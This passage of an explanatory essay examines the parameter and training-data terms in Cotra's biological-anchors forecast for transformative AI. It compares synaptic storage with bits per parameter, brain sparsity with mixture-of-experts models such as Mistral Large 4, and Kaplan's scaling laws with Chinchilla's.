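Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Since the tokens follow no pattern, a network can predict them only by storing them. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits the network's predictions would save when compressing each sequence. A network that correctly predicts a sequence with certainty saves all 704 bits, so it must have stored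 them. The researchers added up the savings over the dataset, then enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising.

Storage stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.9 million parameters, for example, held about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. The average over 16 network designs was 3.5 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.8 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the precision added only 9% to the storage. These are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to pack the data. The networks had at most about 20 million parameters, and nobody has checked whether the figure holds for a network 15 million times larger.

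Other measurements are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on invented facts, showing each fact 1,000 times, and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter. Reducing the parameters to 8 bits after training did not lower this figure, but reducing them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies a test like that of Morris and colleagues to adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model. The best adapters stored 2 bits per parameter, again as a lower bound. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of undisclosed models from the facts they can recall, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

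The figures of 4.7 bits per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter are close, but they measure different things. The first is based on how many synaptic strengths can be told apart under a microscope, while the second is the amount of data per parameter that a network actually reproduced. A brain has to read its synapses through the firing of its neurons, which must recover less information than the microscope shows. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, a theoretical study of synapses with up to about eight strengths, finds that the number of strengths hardly affects the information per synapse when few synapses are involved. When there are many synapses, extra strengths help, but each synapse contributes less as the number of synapses grows. In a fair comparison, a synapse's strength would probably hold no more information than a parameter.

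### What a synapse count leaves out

A synapse stores information in its location as well as its strength. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives simple upper bounds for both. A synapse that can take any of N strengths stores at most log₂ N bits in its strength, and one that could have formed on any of n target cells stores at most log₂ n bits in its location. With 1,000 possible targets, location can store up to about 10 bits, twice the highest estimate for strength.

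How much of this the brain uses is very uncertain. *Cellular computation and cognition* gives 1e20 bits for a table of every possible connection among 1e10 cortical neurons, but calls such a table absurd in practice, since development fixes most of the wiring in advance. If each neuron could make or break connections with only ten others, the total would be 1e11 bits, or a thousandth of a bit for each of 1e14 synapses. The small turnover of spines in adult mice suggests that adult brains do rewire themselves, but slowly.

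A dense artificial layer doesn't need a separate record of which units are connected, because training can switch off any connection by setting its parameter near zero. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* points out that real neurons are sparsely connected even to their neighbours. If one in ten possible connections existed in a patch of cortex, a dense layer that copied the patch would need ten parameters for each synapse. But an artificial network doesn't have to copy the patch, and could use the other nine parameters for something else.

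Synapses also change on several timescales. During a burst of spikes, a synapse that seldom responds briefly becomes more responsive, while one that usually responds soon becomes less responsive. Slower variables may protect old memories, as in the simulated synapses with 30 extra variables each. A trained network keeps its short-term information in the text it has processed so far, not in its parameters, and common training methods store a few extra numbers per parameter that developers discard at the end. These synaptic changes therefore add more to the resources needed for learning than to the size of the finished model.

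Each neuron also has its own properties, such as how easily it fires. With 100 adjustable properties per neuron, 1e11 neurons would add 1e13 numbers, about 3% of 3e14. If cells of the same type follow the same rules, computation inside dendrites might require many more FLOP without many more learned numbers.

### Work per signal

A dense network uses every parameter on every pass, with no error beyond rounding. At four tokens a second, a person's reading speed, it uses each parameter four times a second. A synapse receives roughly 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and many of these have no effect because they release no transmitter. Bartol and colleagues consider release probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5. With one spike a second and a release probability of 0.2, a synapse passes on a signal once every five seconds on average, a twentieth as often as the network uses each parameter.

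This unreliability limits how precisely a neuron can use a synapse's strength. If each spike succeeds with probability p, the number of spikes needed to average the noise down to a relative error of e is (1 − p) ÷ (p × e²). With p at 0.2 and an error of 8.3%, the precision that Bartol and colleagues measured, a neuron needs 581 spikes, which takes nearly ten minutes at one spike a second. That is too slow for tasks such as catching a ball. But a neuron can add up many synapses at once, and 16 synapses of equal strength that receive the same spike would bring the error down to 50%. On this view, a group of synapses is needed to do the work of one rather imprecise parameter.

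The noise may also be useful. Bartol and colleagues suggest that it saves energy or works like dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network to keep it from merely memorising its examples. If so, averaging the noise away would understate what a synapse does. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike in case a synapse does more with a signal than multiply it by a fixed number.

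Artificial networks can also use one stored parameter in many places, which engineers call weight sharing. To detect edges across the whole visual field, a brain needs a detector for each part of the field, and each detector needs its own synapses, because no known mechanism copies the strengths from one to another. A convolutional network stores the filter for an edge once and applies it everywhere. The image classifier ResNet-152 does about 11.3 billion multiplications per picture with its 60 million parameters, so it uses each about 190 times. (Carlsmith's figure of 1e10 FLOP evidently counts a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as one operation.) A brain circuit that did the same job in the same way would need a separate synapse for each use, or about 11 billion in total, so equating synapses with parameters would overestimate the size of the network by a factor of about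 190.

Transformers share weights too, applying the same parameters to every token in a text. A reader likewise uses the same synapses for each word in turn, so this sharing doesn't reduce the number of parameters a network needs relative to the brain's synapses. Sharing reduces it only for work that the brain does in many places at the same time.

### General knowledge with a hundredth of the connections

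Digital Scholarship quotes an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the journalist Scott Pelley that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, while the human brain has about 100 trillion. Yet a chatbot "knows far more than you do", he said, so it probably has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections. If that advantage held for every ability, a transformative model would need about 3e12 parameters instead of 3e14.

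One weakness in the argument is that general knowledge takes up little space. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the 20.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and textbooks contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters at 2 bits each. At 4.7 bits each, it would fit into 3 billion synapses, or 0.003% of the brain's total. However, the space a network needs depends on how often training repeats the facts. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters if training repeated the facts 100 times.

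People lack this knowledge mainly because they cannot absorb it fast enough. Reading those 20.5 billion words once, at four words a second without sleep, would take about 160 years. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports an estimate by Zheng and Meister that human behaviour, averaged over activities such as reading, typing and memorising digits, runs at about 10 bits a second. At that rate, a billion seconds gives 1e10 bits. The brain's 1e14 synapses, at 5 bits each, could hold 5e14 bits, or 50,000 times as much. The chatbot may therefore have more general knowledge because it has read more, in which case its advantage is weak evidence about how efficiently it uses its connections.

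A common reply to Hinton is that knowing many facts is different from having skills. Someone who can recite facts about chemistry and law may be unable to run a laboratory or win a case. If facts take few parameters to store, a model's large lead in recalling them is weak evidence of how many parameters those skills need. This reply becomes weaker as models of similar size acquire the skills too.

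Another reply is that people learn from far less data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. A person reading five tokens a second would need about 95,000 years to read that much. Models can do it through weight sharing, in which many chips hold the same parameters, process different texts and pool the adjustments. People cannot pool their synapses. The brain may need many synapses because it learns from little text, while a network can manage with fewer parameters because it trains on much more. In that case, Hinton's factor of 100 reflects the network's extra data, and a small transformative model would need that data too.

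However, the gap in data is hard to measure. Comparing an adult with an untrained network exaggerates how little data people need, because the adult has already had a childhood of learning. A trained language model can also pick up a new task from a few examples. If sensory data count, people receive plenty. The cone cells of one eye take in more than 1e9 bits a second, enough to match the 15 trillion tokens (about 7 terabytes) within a day. Most of this visual data is repetitive, but nobody knows how much of it the brain learns from.

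### Which synapses to count

Hinton compared a chatbot with the whole brain, including the parts that control breathing and posture. Counting only the cortex, which handles most of language, planning and perception, would lower the synapse count. With 1e10 neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, the cortex would have 1e13 to 1e14 synapses. The upper end is more likely, because the most common neurons outside the cortex, the small granule cells of the cerebellum, have only a few inputs each and lower the whole-brain average. Karbowski and Urban also found that spines in the cerebellum vary much less in size than those elsewhere, which suggests that each stores less information.

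The language areas are too small a part of the cortex to compare with a chatbot, which also answers questions about physics and plans holidays. People use much more of the cortex for those tasks, and people who lose their language after a stroke can often still solve problems that need no words. If the language areas made up a twentieth of the cortex, a figure assumed for illustration, they would have 5e11 to 5e12 synapses, about as many as Hinton's chatbot has parameters.

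Two considerations favour basing the neural network anchors on the whole brain rather than the cortex alone. First, the brain is evidence that a certain amount of computation is enough, and nobody has seen a cortex do a job without the rest of the brain. Second, Cotra already lowered her estimate by about an order of magnitude because a transformative model would not need all of a brain's skills, so counting only the cortex would make much the same deduction twice.

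### How far each adjustment moves the count

The table applies each adjustment separately to a brain of 3e14 synapses. The values in the storage rows are based on 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, they would all be 1.8 times higher.

| Assumption | Equivalent parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter per synapse | 3e14 | none |
| Equal storage, 4.7 bits per synapse | 4e14 | 1.3 times more |
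| Equal storage, 1 bit per synapse | 8e13 | 3.6 times fewer |
| Equal storage, 4.7 bits plus 10 for the choice of target | 1.2e15 | 4 times more |
| 100 adjustable properties for each neuron | 3.1e14 | 3% more |
| 16 noisy synapses do the work of one parameter | 2e13 | 16 times fewer |
| Weight sharing replaces half of all synapses, at 190 to 1 | 1.5e14 | 2 times fewer |
| Cortex only | 1e13 to 1e14 | 3 to 30 times fewer |
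| Language areas only, at a twentieth of the cortex | 5e11 to 5e12 | 60 to 600 times fewer |
| Hinton's ratio, applied to all abilities | 3e12 | 100 times fewer |

Multiplying these factors would count some differences several times. Hinton's ratio, for example, already includes whatever the chatbot gains from weight sharing and from having no body to control. The storage measurements, which are the best supported, change the parameter count by less than a factor of five in either direction. If F stays fixed and α is 0.8, four times as many parameters would roughly triple the training cost, and a hundredth as many would cut it about fortyfold.

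## Sparse activity in brains and mixture-of-experts models

Cotra's conversion from F to P treats a transformative model as a dense network, which uses all its parameters on every pass. Most neurons in a brain are nearly silent at any moment, and many of the largest language models of 2026 use only a minority of their parameters for any one token. Such systems store many more connections than they use at once, so a comparison with the brain depends on whether we count all the connections or only those in use.

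### Why few neurons fire at once

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated how many neurons can be active from the energy the cortex consumes. The human cortex uses about 3.4e21 molecules of ATP, the molecule that powers cells, per minute. Roughly half goes to upkeep unrelated to signalling. Another 38% maintains the resting voltage of neurons and glia, which neurons need in order to fire. That leaves about 13%, or 3.9e20 molecules per minute, for restoring the ions that spikes move. One spike uses about 2.2e9 molecules, mostly because it sets off currents at thousands of synapses. Divided among 1.9e10 cortical neurons, the remaining ATP supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, the figure Carlsmith drew on.

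Neurons taking part in a task fire much faster than that, at up to 100 spikes a second in monkeys. Lennie took 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. The energy supply can support that rate in only one neuron in 312 if all the others are silent. Under the assumptions that raise the average to 0.94 spikes a second, the share is about one in 53.

The brain's total energy use barely changes with mental effort, so it has to divide a fixed supply among regions according to the task, and some get more than the average. Glucose use in the visual cortex, for example, rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering picture. Lennie calculated that this would let between one in 63 and one in 25 neurons there fire strongly.

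Energy budgets differ in their details. One for the rat's cortex, where a spike uses less than a third as much energy as in the human cortex, implies that up to 15% of neurons can be active at once. More recent work on the human cortex divides the energy differently from Lennie, partly because it assumes different figures for the number of synapses and how reliably they transmit, but its total for the grey matter is close to Lennie's.

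Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain already accounts for sparse activity by using low firing rates, but the synapse count includes every synapse, no matter how rarely it receives a spike.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Between its attention steps, a transformer passes each token through a feed-forward block. These blocks hold about two thirds of the parameters in a dense model such as GPT-3. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each block, or nearly every block, with many alternative blocks called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a study from Amazon, describe a typical design:

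1. The token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers that represents it in its context.
2. The router, a small table with one row of parameters per expert, multiplies each row by the list and adds up the results, which gives every expert a score.
3. The layer selects the few experts with the highest scores.
4. Each selected expert, a small network of two layers, processes the token. The others do nothing.
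5. The layer adds the experts' outputs together, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

Many designs add a shared expert that processes every token. The router is small and takes little compute. With 128 experts and 12,288 numbers representing each token, it has about 1.6 million parameters and uses about 3 million FLOP per token.

Training is unstable because the router starts with random parameters and learns along with the experts. An expert that receives more tokens early on improves faster, so the router selects it even more often, and the parameters of rarely selected experts are wasted. Sarkar and colleagues counter this by adding a small bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, they raise the bonus for experts that received too few tokens and lower it for those that received too many. The bonus affects only which experts the layer selects, not how much weight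 it gives their outputs. Random noise in the selection also occasionally lets in experts that would otherwise have narrowly missed out.

A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, determine how much computation it does. Its sparsity is the share of parameters it leaves idle, so a model that uses 5% of its parameters for each token has a sparsity of 95%.

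### Mistral Large 4

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their models' sizes, but the French company Mistral has published the size of Large 4, whose parameters anyone can download. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported 49 billion active parameters when the preview came out on 6 October 2026. Mistral's documentation (2026) gives 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion in total. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains that the higher active figure includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. Each token passes through 4 of 128 experts and a shared one.

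By these figures, the 124 experts that a token skips hold about 998 billion parameters, so one expert, summed over all the layers, has about 8 billion. The four experts that the router selects have about 32 billion. The remaining parameters, about 20 billion, include the attention layers and the shared expert and are used for every token.

At 2 FLOP per active parameter, Large 4 does about 9.8e10 FLOP per token. It has six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does less than a third of the computation. Averaged over all its parameters, that is 0.09 FLOP per parameter per pass, well below the 1 to 100 that Cotra took as typical. Mistral's Small 4, a much smaller model, has a similarly low ratio, using 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters at a time.

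Suppose a transformative model had this design, handled four tokens a second and used 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. The parameter count then depends on which parameters we include:

| Basis for the ratio | FLOP per parameter per pass | FLOP per parameter per second | Parameters if F is 1e16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's fixed shift | not specified | about 30 | 3e14 |
| Large 4, active parameters | 2 | 8 | 1.25e15 |
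| Small 4, total parameters | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.5e16 |
| Large 4, total parameters | 0.09 | 0.37 | 2.7e16 |

Counting total parameters gives about 90 times Cotra's central figure. Counting only active parameters gives the same result as a dense transformer, since both do 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The larger figure still falls inside her overall range of 1e13 to 1e17. Her range extends that far because she allowed for as few as 0.1 passes a second, whereas Large 4's figure is high because it does few FLOP per pass for its total parameter count.

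The synaptic firing rates that led her to allow so few passes fit a sparse model better than a dense one. At four tokens a second, Large 4 uses its average parameter 0.19 times a second, close to Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes a second for the average neuron. The match is partly coincidence, since the same model writing 50 tokens a second would use its average parameter more than twice a second.

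If P in Cotra's training formula means total parameters, then with α at 0.8, a model with 2.7e16 total parameters would take about 36 times as much computation to train as one with her central parameter count. If P means active parameters, the factor is about 3.

### Which count governs ability and data

In the Apple study *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models of many sizes and sparsities under fixed budgets of training computation. They compared the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so 1e20 FLOP is enough to train a model with a billion active parameters on about 17 billion tokens, or one with half a billion on about 33 billion.

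At every compute budget Abnar and colleagues tried, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best model at a higher sparsity had more total parameters and fewer active ones. They explain that extra stored parameters let a model fit the data better, while fewer active ones leave computation for more tokens. Sparsity stopped helping only when they held total parameters fixed, because a small model that uses few of its parameters does too little computation on each token. They counted only FLOP, not memory.

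The advantage did not carry over to every task. On tests of language understanding, common sense and general knowledge, models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their sparsity. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage given to the model, denser models did better than sparse ones with the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suggest that computation per token matters more there, but they had not tested this. They also cite a 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues in which extra experts kept improving memorisation, while reasoning performance levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total parameters. Letting the models write out their reasoning reduced the problem, and it helped sparse models more than dense ones with similar numbers of active parameters.

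Sarkar and colleagues fitted a formula to models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total:

**Loss = 8.46 ÷ N^0.105 + 88.3 ÷ D^0.207 + 0.183 ÷ (1 − S)^0.125 + 0.712 ÷ ((1 − S)^0.557 × N^0.170 × G^0.951) + 0.313**

N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the sparsity. G measures how small the experts are. When G is 4, each expert is a quarter as wide as the dense block it replaces. On models left out of the fit, the formula's typical error was about 0.008.

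We can use it to compare the two counts. For a model with 10 billion total and 1 billion active parameters, with G at 4, doubling the total while keeping the active count fixed lowers the predicted loss by 0.027. Doubling the active count while keeping the total fixed lowers it by 0.025. These reductions are similar, but only the second requires more FLOP, nearly doubling the amount per token. If the model instead starts with 20 billion total and 1 billion active parameters, doubling the total lowers the loss by only 0.020, and doubling the active count lowers it by 0.028. So both counts affect ability, and the sparser the model is, the less it gains from more idle parameters.

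The formula gives a clearer answer about data, implying that the ideal number of training tokens depends almost entirely on a model's total parameters. The ideal is the number at which a little more computation would help equally whether it went to data or to size. With 5 billion total parameters, it is about 160 billion tokens if the model uses a tenth of them and 170 billion if it uses half. That is 31 to 34 tokens per total parameter, but 310 per active parameter in the first case and 68 in the second. These amounts are rough because, as Sarkar and colleagues warn, their experiments determine several of the formula's numbers only in combination. Nobody has tested the formula at anything like 1e14 parameters.

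Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones shrank as the models grew. According to Abnar and colleagues, Ludziejewski's team attributed this in 2024 partly to Clark's team having trained every model on the same number of tokens. When larger models got more data and smaller experts, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones at every computing budget.

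### Sparsity and memory

If the total sets the data requirement, it belongs in the training formula as P. The resulting figure of 36 times Cotra's cost assumes that developers would keep F at 1e16 and add idle parameters until they had 2.7e16. At one byte per parameter, one copy of such a model would fill the memory of about 190,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. Running it at 1e16 FLOP/s would need only about 100 of the V100 chips of 2020. Developers would not build a machine with so much memory relative to its computing speed if a smaller model could do the job.

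The Amazon study examined hardware limits of this kind. When Sarkar and colleagues counted only FLOP, the best sparsity was always the highest they had tested. For a cluster of four servers running for five days, this put the best sparsity at 98.5%, but models sparser than 96% spent so much time moving data between chips that the cluster couldn't finish training them. Once the researchers included such overheads, the best sparsity was lower, and its predicted loss was 0.031 below that of the 98.5% model. According to Sarkar and colleagues, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, which Ludziejewski and colleagues published in 2025, reaches a similar conclusion about memory. Adding experts lowers the loss at the same computation per token, but it also uses more of the chips' memory, so the best number of experts depends on the available memory.

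Developers usually adopt sparsity to reduce the computation needed to run a capable model, so it may be more realistic to hold the total at Cotra's 3e14 and let F fall. With Large 4's ratio, a model of that size needs only about 1.1e14 FLOP per subjective second. It would need the same amount of training data as in Cotra's central estimates, but about 90 times less training computation. The results on reasoning and reading comprehension leave it unclear whether a model with so little active computation could do the work, and the experiments so far cover only small models.

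The scaling laws differ on this point. In Sarkar and colleagues' formula, the third term is a penalty that remains however large the model or its training data. At Large 4's sparsity, it is 0.07 higher than in a model that uses half its parameters. In Abnar and colleagues' formula, the exponent in this term has the opposite sign, so the term shrinks as sparsity rises. The two teams define sparsity slightly differently, one by parameters and the other by experts, and the Amazon team lists this exponent among those that cannot be determined from its data alone.

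### Parameters that need almost no computation

Language models already contain some parameters that need no arithmetic. The first layer is a table with a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model reads the row for the token it is processing. With 50,000 tokens and 12,288 numbers per row, the table has about 600 million parameters, of which the model uses 12,288 per token.

Designers can extend the idea to a much larger memory whose rows are learned in training. For example, they could add a memory of a trillion parameters, about 81 million rows, to a model of GPT-3's size and have it read ten rows for each token and add them up. The additions take about 120,000 FLOP. Scoring all 81 million rows to find the right ones would take far more, but designers can arrange the rows in a grid of 9,000 by 9,000 so that the model scores only the 9,000 positions along each side. That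 takes about 2e8 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the computation the model already does for each token. The model then has nearly seven times as many parameters but does almost the same amount of computation per token. A 2024 paper by He proposed PEER, a method for choosing among a very large number of very small experts, which brings mixture-of-experts models close to this kind of memory.

With a memory like this, the designer can make the ratio of FLOP to parameters as low as they like, so dividing 1e16 by it can give any parameter count. That count would be a poor guide to ability, because a row that the model reads and adds can supply a fact but does no further work on the problem. If Jelassi and colleagues are right about memorisation and reasoning, lookup memories should improve a model's recall much more than its ability to run a laboratory. It would be better to leave such memories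 out of a parameter count used as a guide to ability, or to report them separately.

### How far the analogy with the brain goes

Mixture-of-experts models resemble the brain in that both store far more than they use at once, because using more would take more energy or computation. Different parts of the cortex also specialise, and Lennie's energy budget implies that only some can be active at the same time. Unused capacity still takes up resources in both. The cortex spends about 28% of its energy on keeping neurons at their resting voltage, twice as much as it spends on spikes, and a chip must hold idle experts in memory and keep them connected to the others.

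Mixture-of-experts models resemble the brain less in how they select which parts to use. The router selects experts anew for every token in every layer, so two neighbouring words can go to entirely different experts. A brain region that handles vision keeps doing so from one word to the next, and its connections to the eyes limit what else it could do. Training also works against brain-like specialisation, since it pushes tokens towards underused experts until all are about equally busy. The brain has no need to keep its regions equally busy, and Lennie argues that it lacks the energy to do so.

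The experts in a mixture-of-experts model start with the same architecture but different random weights, and they train together on the same text to predict the next token. Brain regions differ in cell types and wiring before much learning has happened, and they receive different inputs. If synapses in the cerebellum also store less information than those elsewhere, as Karbowski and Urban's measurements suggest, a single ratio of synapses to parameters would be misleading.

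The brain also switches units off more finely than a mixture-of-experts model does. Once the router has chosen an expert, the computer uses every parameter in it, including those that multiply zeros. The brain saves energy neuron by neuron, in busy regions as well as quiet ones. The visual cortex is one of the most active parts of the brain, but by Lennie's figures at least 96% of its neurons are not firing strongly even when it is busiest.

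## From parameter count to training data

In Cotra's training formula, the term K × P^α gives the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters. Researchers who study scaling laws count data in tokens, so the comparisons below treat each data point as one token, which suits a model that learns to predict text.

### Cotra's values for K and α

Cotra's worked example is a model that learns video games, with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With her central figure of 3e14 parameters, P^0.8 is about 3.8e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14 data points, or about two per parameter. Because α is below 1, larger models need fewer data points per parameter. The number per parameter is 1,700 ÷ P^0.2, which is about 22 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 10 for one the size of GPT-3.

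Her forecast used wide distributions for both quantities. In a reader's reconstruction of it, α has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which implies about a one-in-six chance that data must grow at least as fast as parameters. The reconstruction sets K through the amount of data that a trillion-parameter model needs, with a median of about 160 billion data points and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude.

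The worked example gives 6.8 trillion data points for the same trillion-parameter model, about 40 times the reconstruction's median. Cotra's published results fall between the two. Her medium-horizon median is about a seventh of what the worked example's values imply, which implies roughly 1e14 data points for the transformative model, compared with 1.5e13 in the reconstruction. A K of 1,700 is therefore on the high side of her distribution, but not far into its tail.

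Most of this uncertainty comes from K. A model with 3e14 parameters is 2.5 orders of magnitude larger than one with a trillion, so an error of 0.2 in α changes the estimate of its training data by only half an order of magnitude.

According to Epoch AI, Cotra based her data requirements on a mix of machine learning theory and empirical results. The theory is easiest to follow if we suppose that a network's error has one part that shrinks as the network grows and another that shrinks as it sees more data:

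**Error = A ÷ P^x + B ÷ D^y**

D is the number of data points, and A, B, x and y are constants. If the second part is much larger than the first, adding parameters barely helps, and if the first is much larger, adding data barely helps. To keep the two parts in proportion, D has to grow as P^(x/y), so α = x/y.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at Epoch AI, lists some results that support an α of 1. For single-layer networks, data should rise in proportion to parameters. Several results for other simple cases, including two-layer networks, give values of one half for both x and y, so α is again 1. But researchers dispute how far classical learning theory applies to deep networks.

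The best experimental evidence in 2020 came from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that they studied language models limited by size, data or computation, and found a power law in each case. Their fitted exponents were about 0.076 for size and 0.103 for data, which makes α about 0.74, close to Cotra's 0.8.

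### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Kaplan's team also derived a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text when fresh text is unlimited. They found that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.73. Computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the number of tokens grows only as computation to the power 0.27, or as parameters to the power 0.37. Following this rule would have meant using most of any extra computation for a bigger model rather than more text.

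In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the work with more than 400 models and found that the best number of tokens rose in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This differed from Kaplan's result partly because of the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, while Hoffmann's team matched the schedule to the length of the run.

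The DeepMind team tested their rule with a model called Chinchilla. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about the same computation, and it did better on nearly every test.

These rules give very different amounts of training data for a model of transformative size. The table's figures for Kaplan's exponents are scaled from GPT-3, which was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter.

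| Rule | α | Data points for 3e14 parameters | Per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, splitting a compute budget | 0.37 | 5e12 | 0.02 |
| Kaplan, balancing size and data | 0.74 | 7e13 | 0.25 |
| Cotra's worked example | 0.8 | 6.5e14 | 2 |
| Hoffmann (Chinchilla) | 1 | 6e15 | 20 |

Cotra's example and the Chinchilla rule give the same amount of training data for a model with about 4.4 billion parameters. For larger models, her formula gives less, about a ninth as much at 3e14 parameters.

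Researchers still disagree about the exact ratio of tokens to parameters, which depends on the equation they fit and on how they train the models. In later checks, though, the ratio has stayed roughly constant as models grow, even after researchers allowed for sizeable errors in the original analysis. The evidence for a linear rule beyond text is much weaker. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* shows that the exponents measured for other kinds of data vary widely, and suggests that many of those experiments were not well optimised, since the early ones on language were not. When a commenter read the range as 0.3 to 1.6, the writer replied that he still thought an exponent of 1 more likely than not.

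The commenter's mental arithmetic turned that range into 1e7 to 1e24 data points. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because it extrapolates from a network with a single parameter, as if the law were exact at that size. Starting from a size that researchers have tested is more reasonable. If a model with 1e11 parameters needs 20 tokens per parameter, one with 3e14 parameters needs about 2e13 tokens in total at an exponent of 0.3 and 7e17 at 1.6. These estimates still differ by four and a half orders of magnitude.

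The exponents may also differ between kinds of data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* uses statistical patterns in text to predict how loss falls as training data grows, and its predictions match experiments closely. If the scaling law depends on the statistics of language, a model that learns from games, video or months of office work could follow a different one.

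### More text than people have written

A person reading five tokens a second would need about 38 million years to read six quadrillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for the benefit of repeating some of it in training.

A transformative model trained at the Chinchilla ratio would therefore need about 20 times all existing public text. Cotra's figure of 6.5e14 is about twice the central estimate of the stock of public text and inside the interval. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 1.5e13 parameters, one twentieth of her central model size.

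This shortage would limit a model that learned only from existing public text, but Cotra's formula counts experience of any kind, including computer-generated experience. Cotra notes that AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, far more than people could have supplied, because it played against copies of itself. She estimates that GPT-3's 300 billion tokens amount to only about 3,000 years of reading. The shortage applies most directly to the short-horizon anchor, whose natural example is a model that predicts text.

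### What the correction does to the anchors

nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, opened a discussion of what Chinchilla meant for Cotra's forecast. In a comment on the blog post, Jacob Hilton pointed out that data appeared to scale linearly with parameters, not as P^0.8, so a transformative model 100,000 times larger than the models of 2022 would take ten times more computation to train than Cotra had estimated. He thought this would delay the forecast by a few years, to the extent that one relied on the neural network anchors.

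The values in Cotra's worked example give almost the same result, with training taking about nine times more computation. The effect on her full distribution is larger. The median training computation rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude when the reader who had reconstructed her model changed α to 1 and gave a trillion-parameter model 21.2 trillion tokens, as Hoffmann's team recommended. About two of those orders of magnitude come from K, since 21.2 trillion is more than a hundred times the old median of 160 billion, and the remaining half an order of magnitude comes from α.

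nostalgebraist decided that the news mattered less than it had first seemed, because Cotra's prior was broad and already gave substantial weight to linear and faster growth. That is true of α, but it doesn't cover the larger part of the correction, which concerns how much data a model of a given size needs to begin with.

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published a few months after the Chinchilla paper, moved her forecast earlier. A commenter objected that the update did not account for Chinchilla, which by itself would push the neural network anchors later. The commenter added that the Chinchilla rule minimises computation rather than cost.

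### A rule for dividing a budget

Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Hilton, suggested that Chinchilla ought to shorten timelines to transformative AI, because developers could now reach any given level of performance with less computation. nostalgebraist agreed that it should shorten real timelines but said it should lengthen Cotra's. Her method fixes the parameter count in advance, so its forecast depends on when developers can train a model of that size, however much better smaller models become.

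The main objection to this part of the method is that a scaling law describes how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, not how large a model a task requires. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares size and data to camera settings. A photographer can get a good picture with a wide aperture and a short exposure or with a narrow aperture and a long one. A scaling law is a guide to the trade-off when both draw on one scarce resource.

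Cotra's central case has 3e14 parameters and 6.5e14 data points. If developers used the same computation but followed the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, they would train a model with about 1e14 parameters on 2e15 tokens, and according to Hoffmann's results it would perform better. Cotra's formula applies the same rule but holds the parameter count at 3e14, which raises the data to 6e15 tokens and multiplies the computation by nine.

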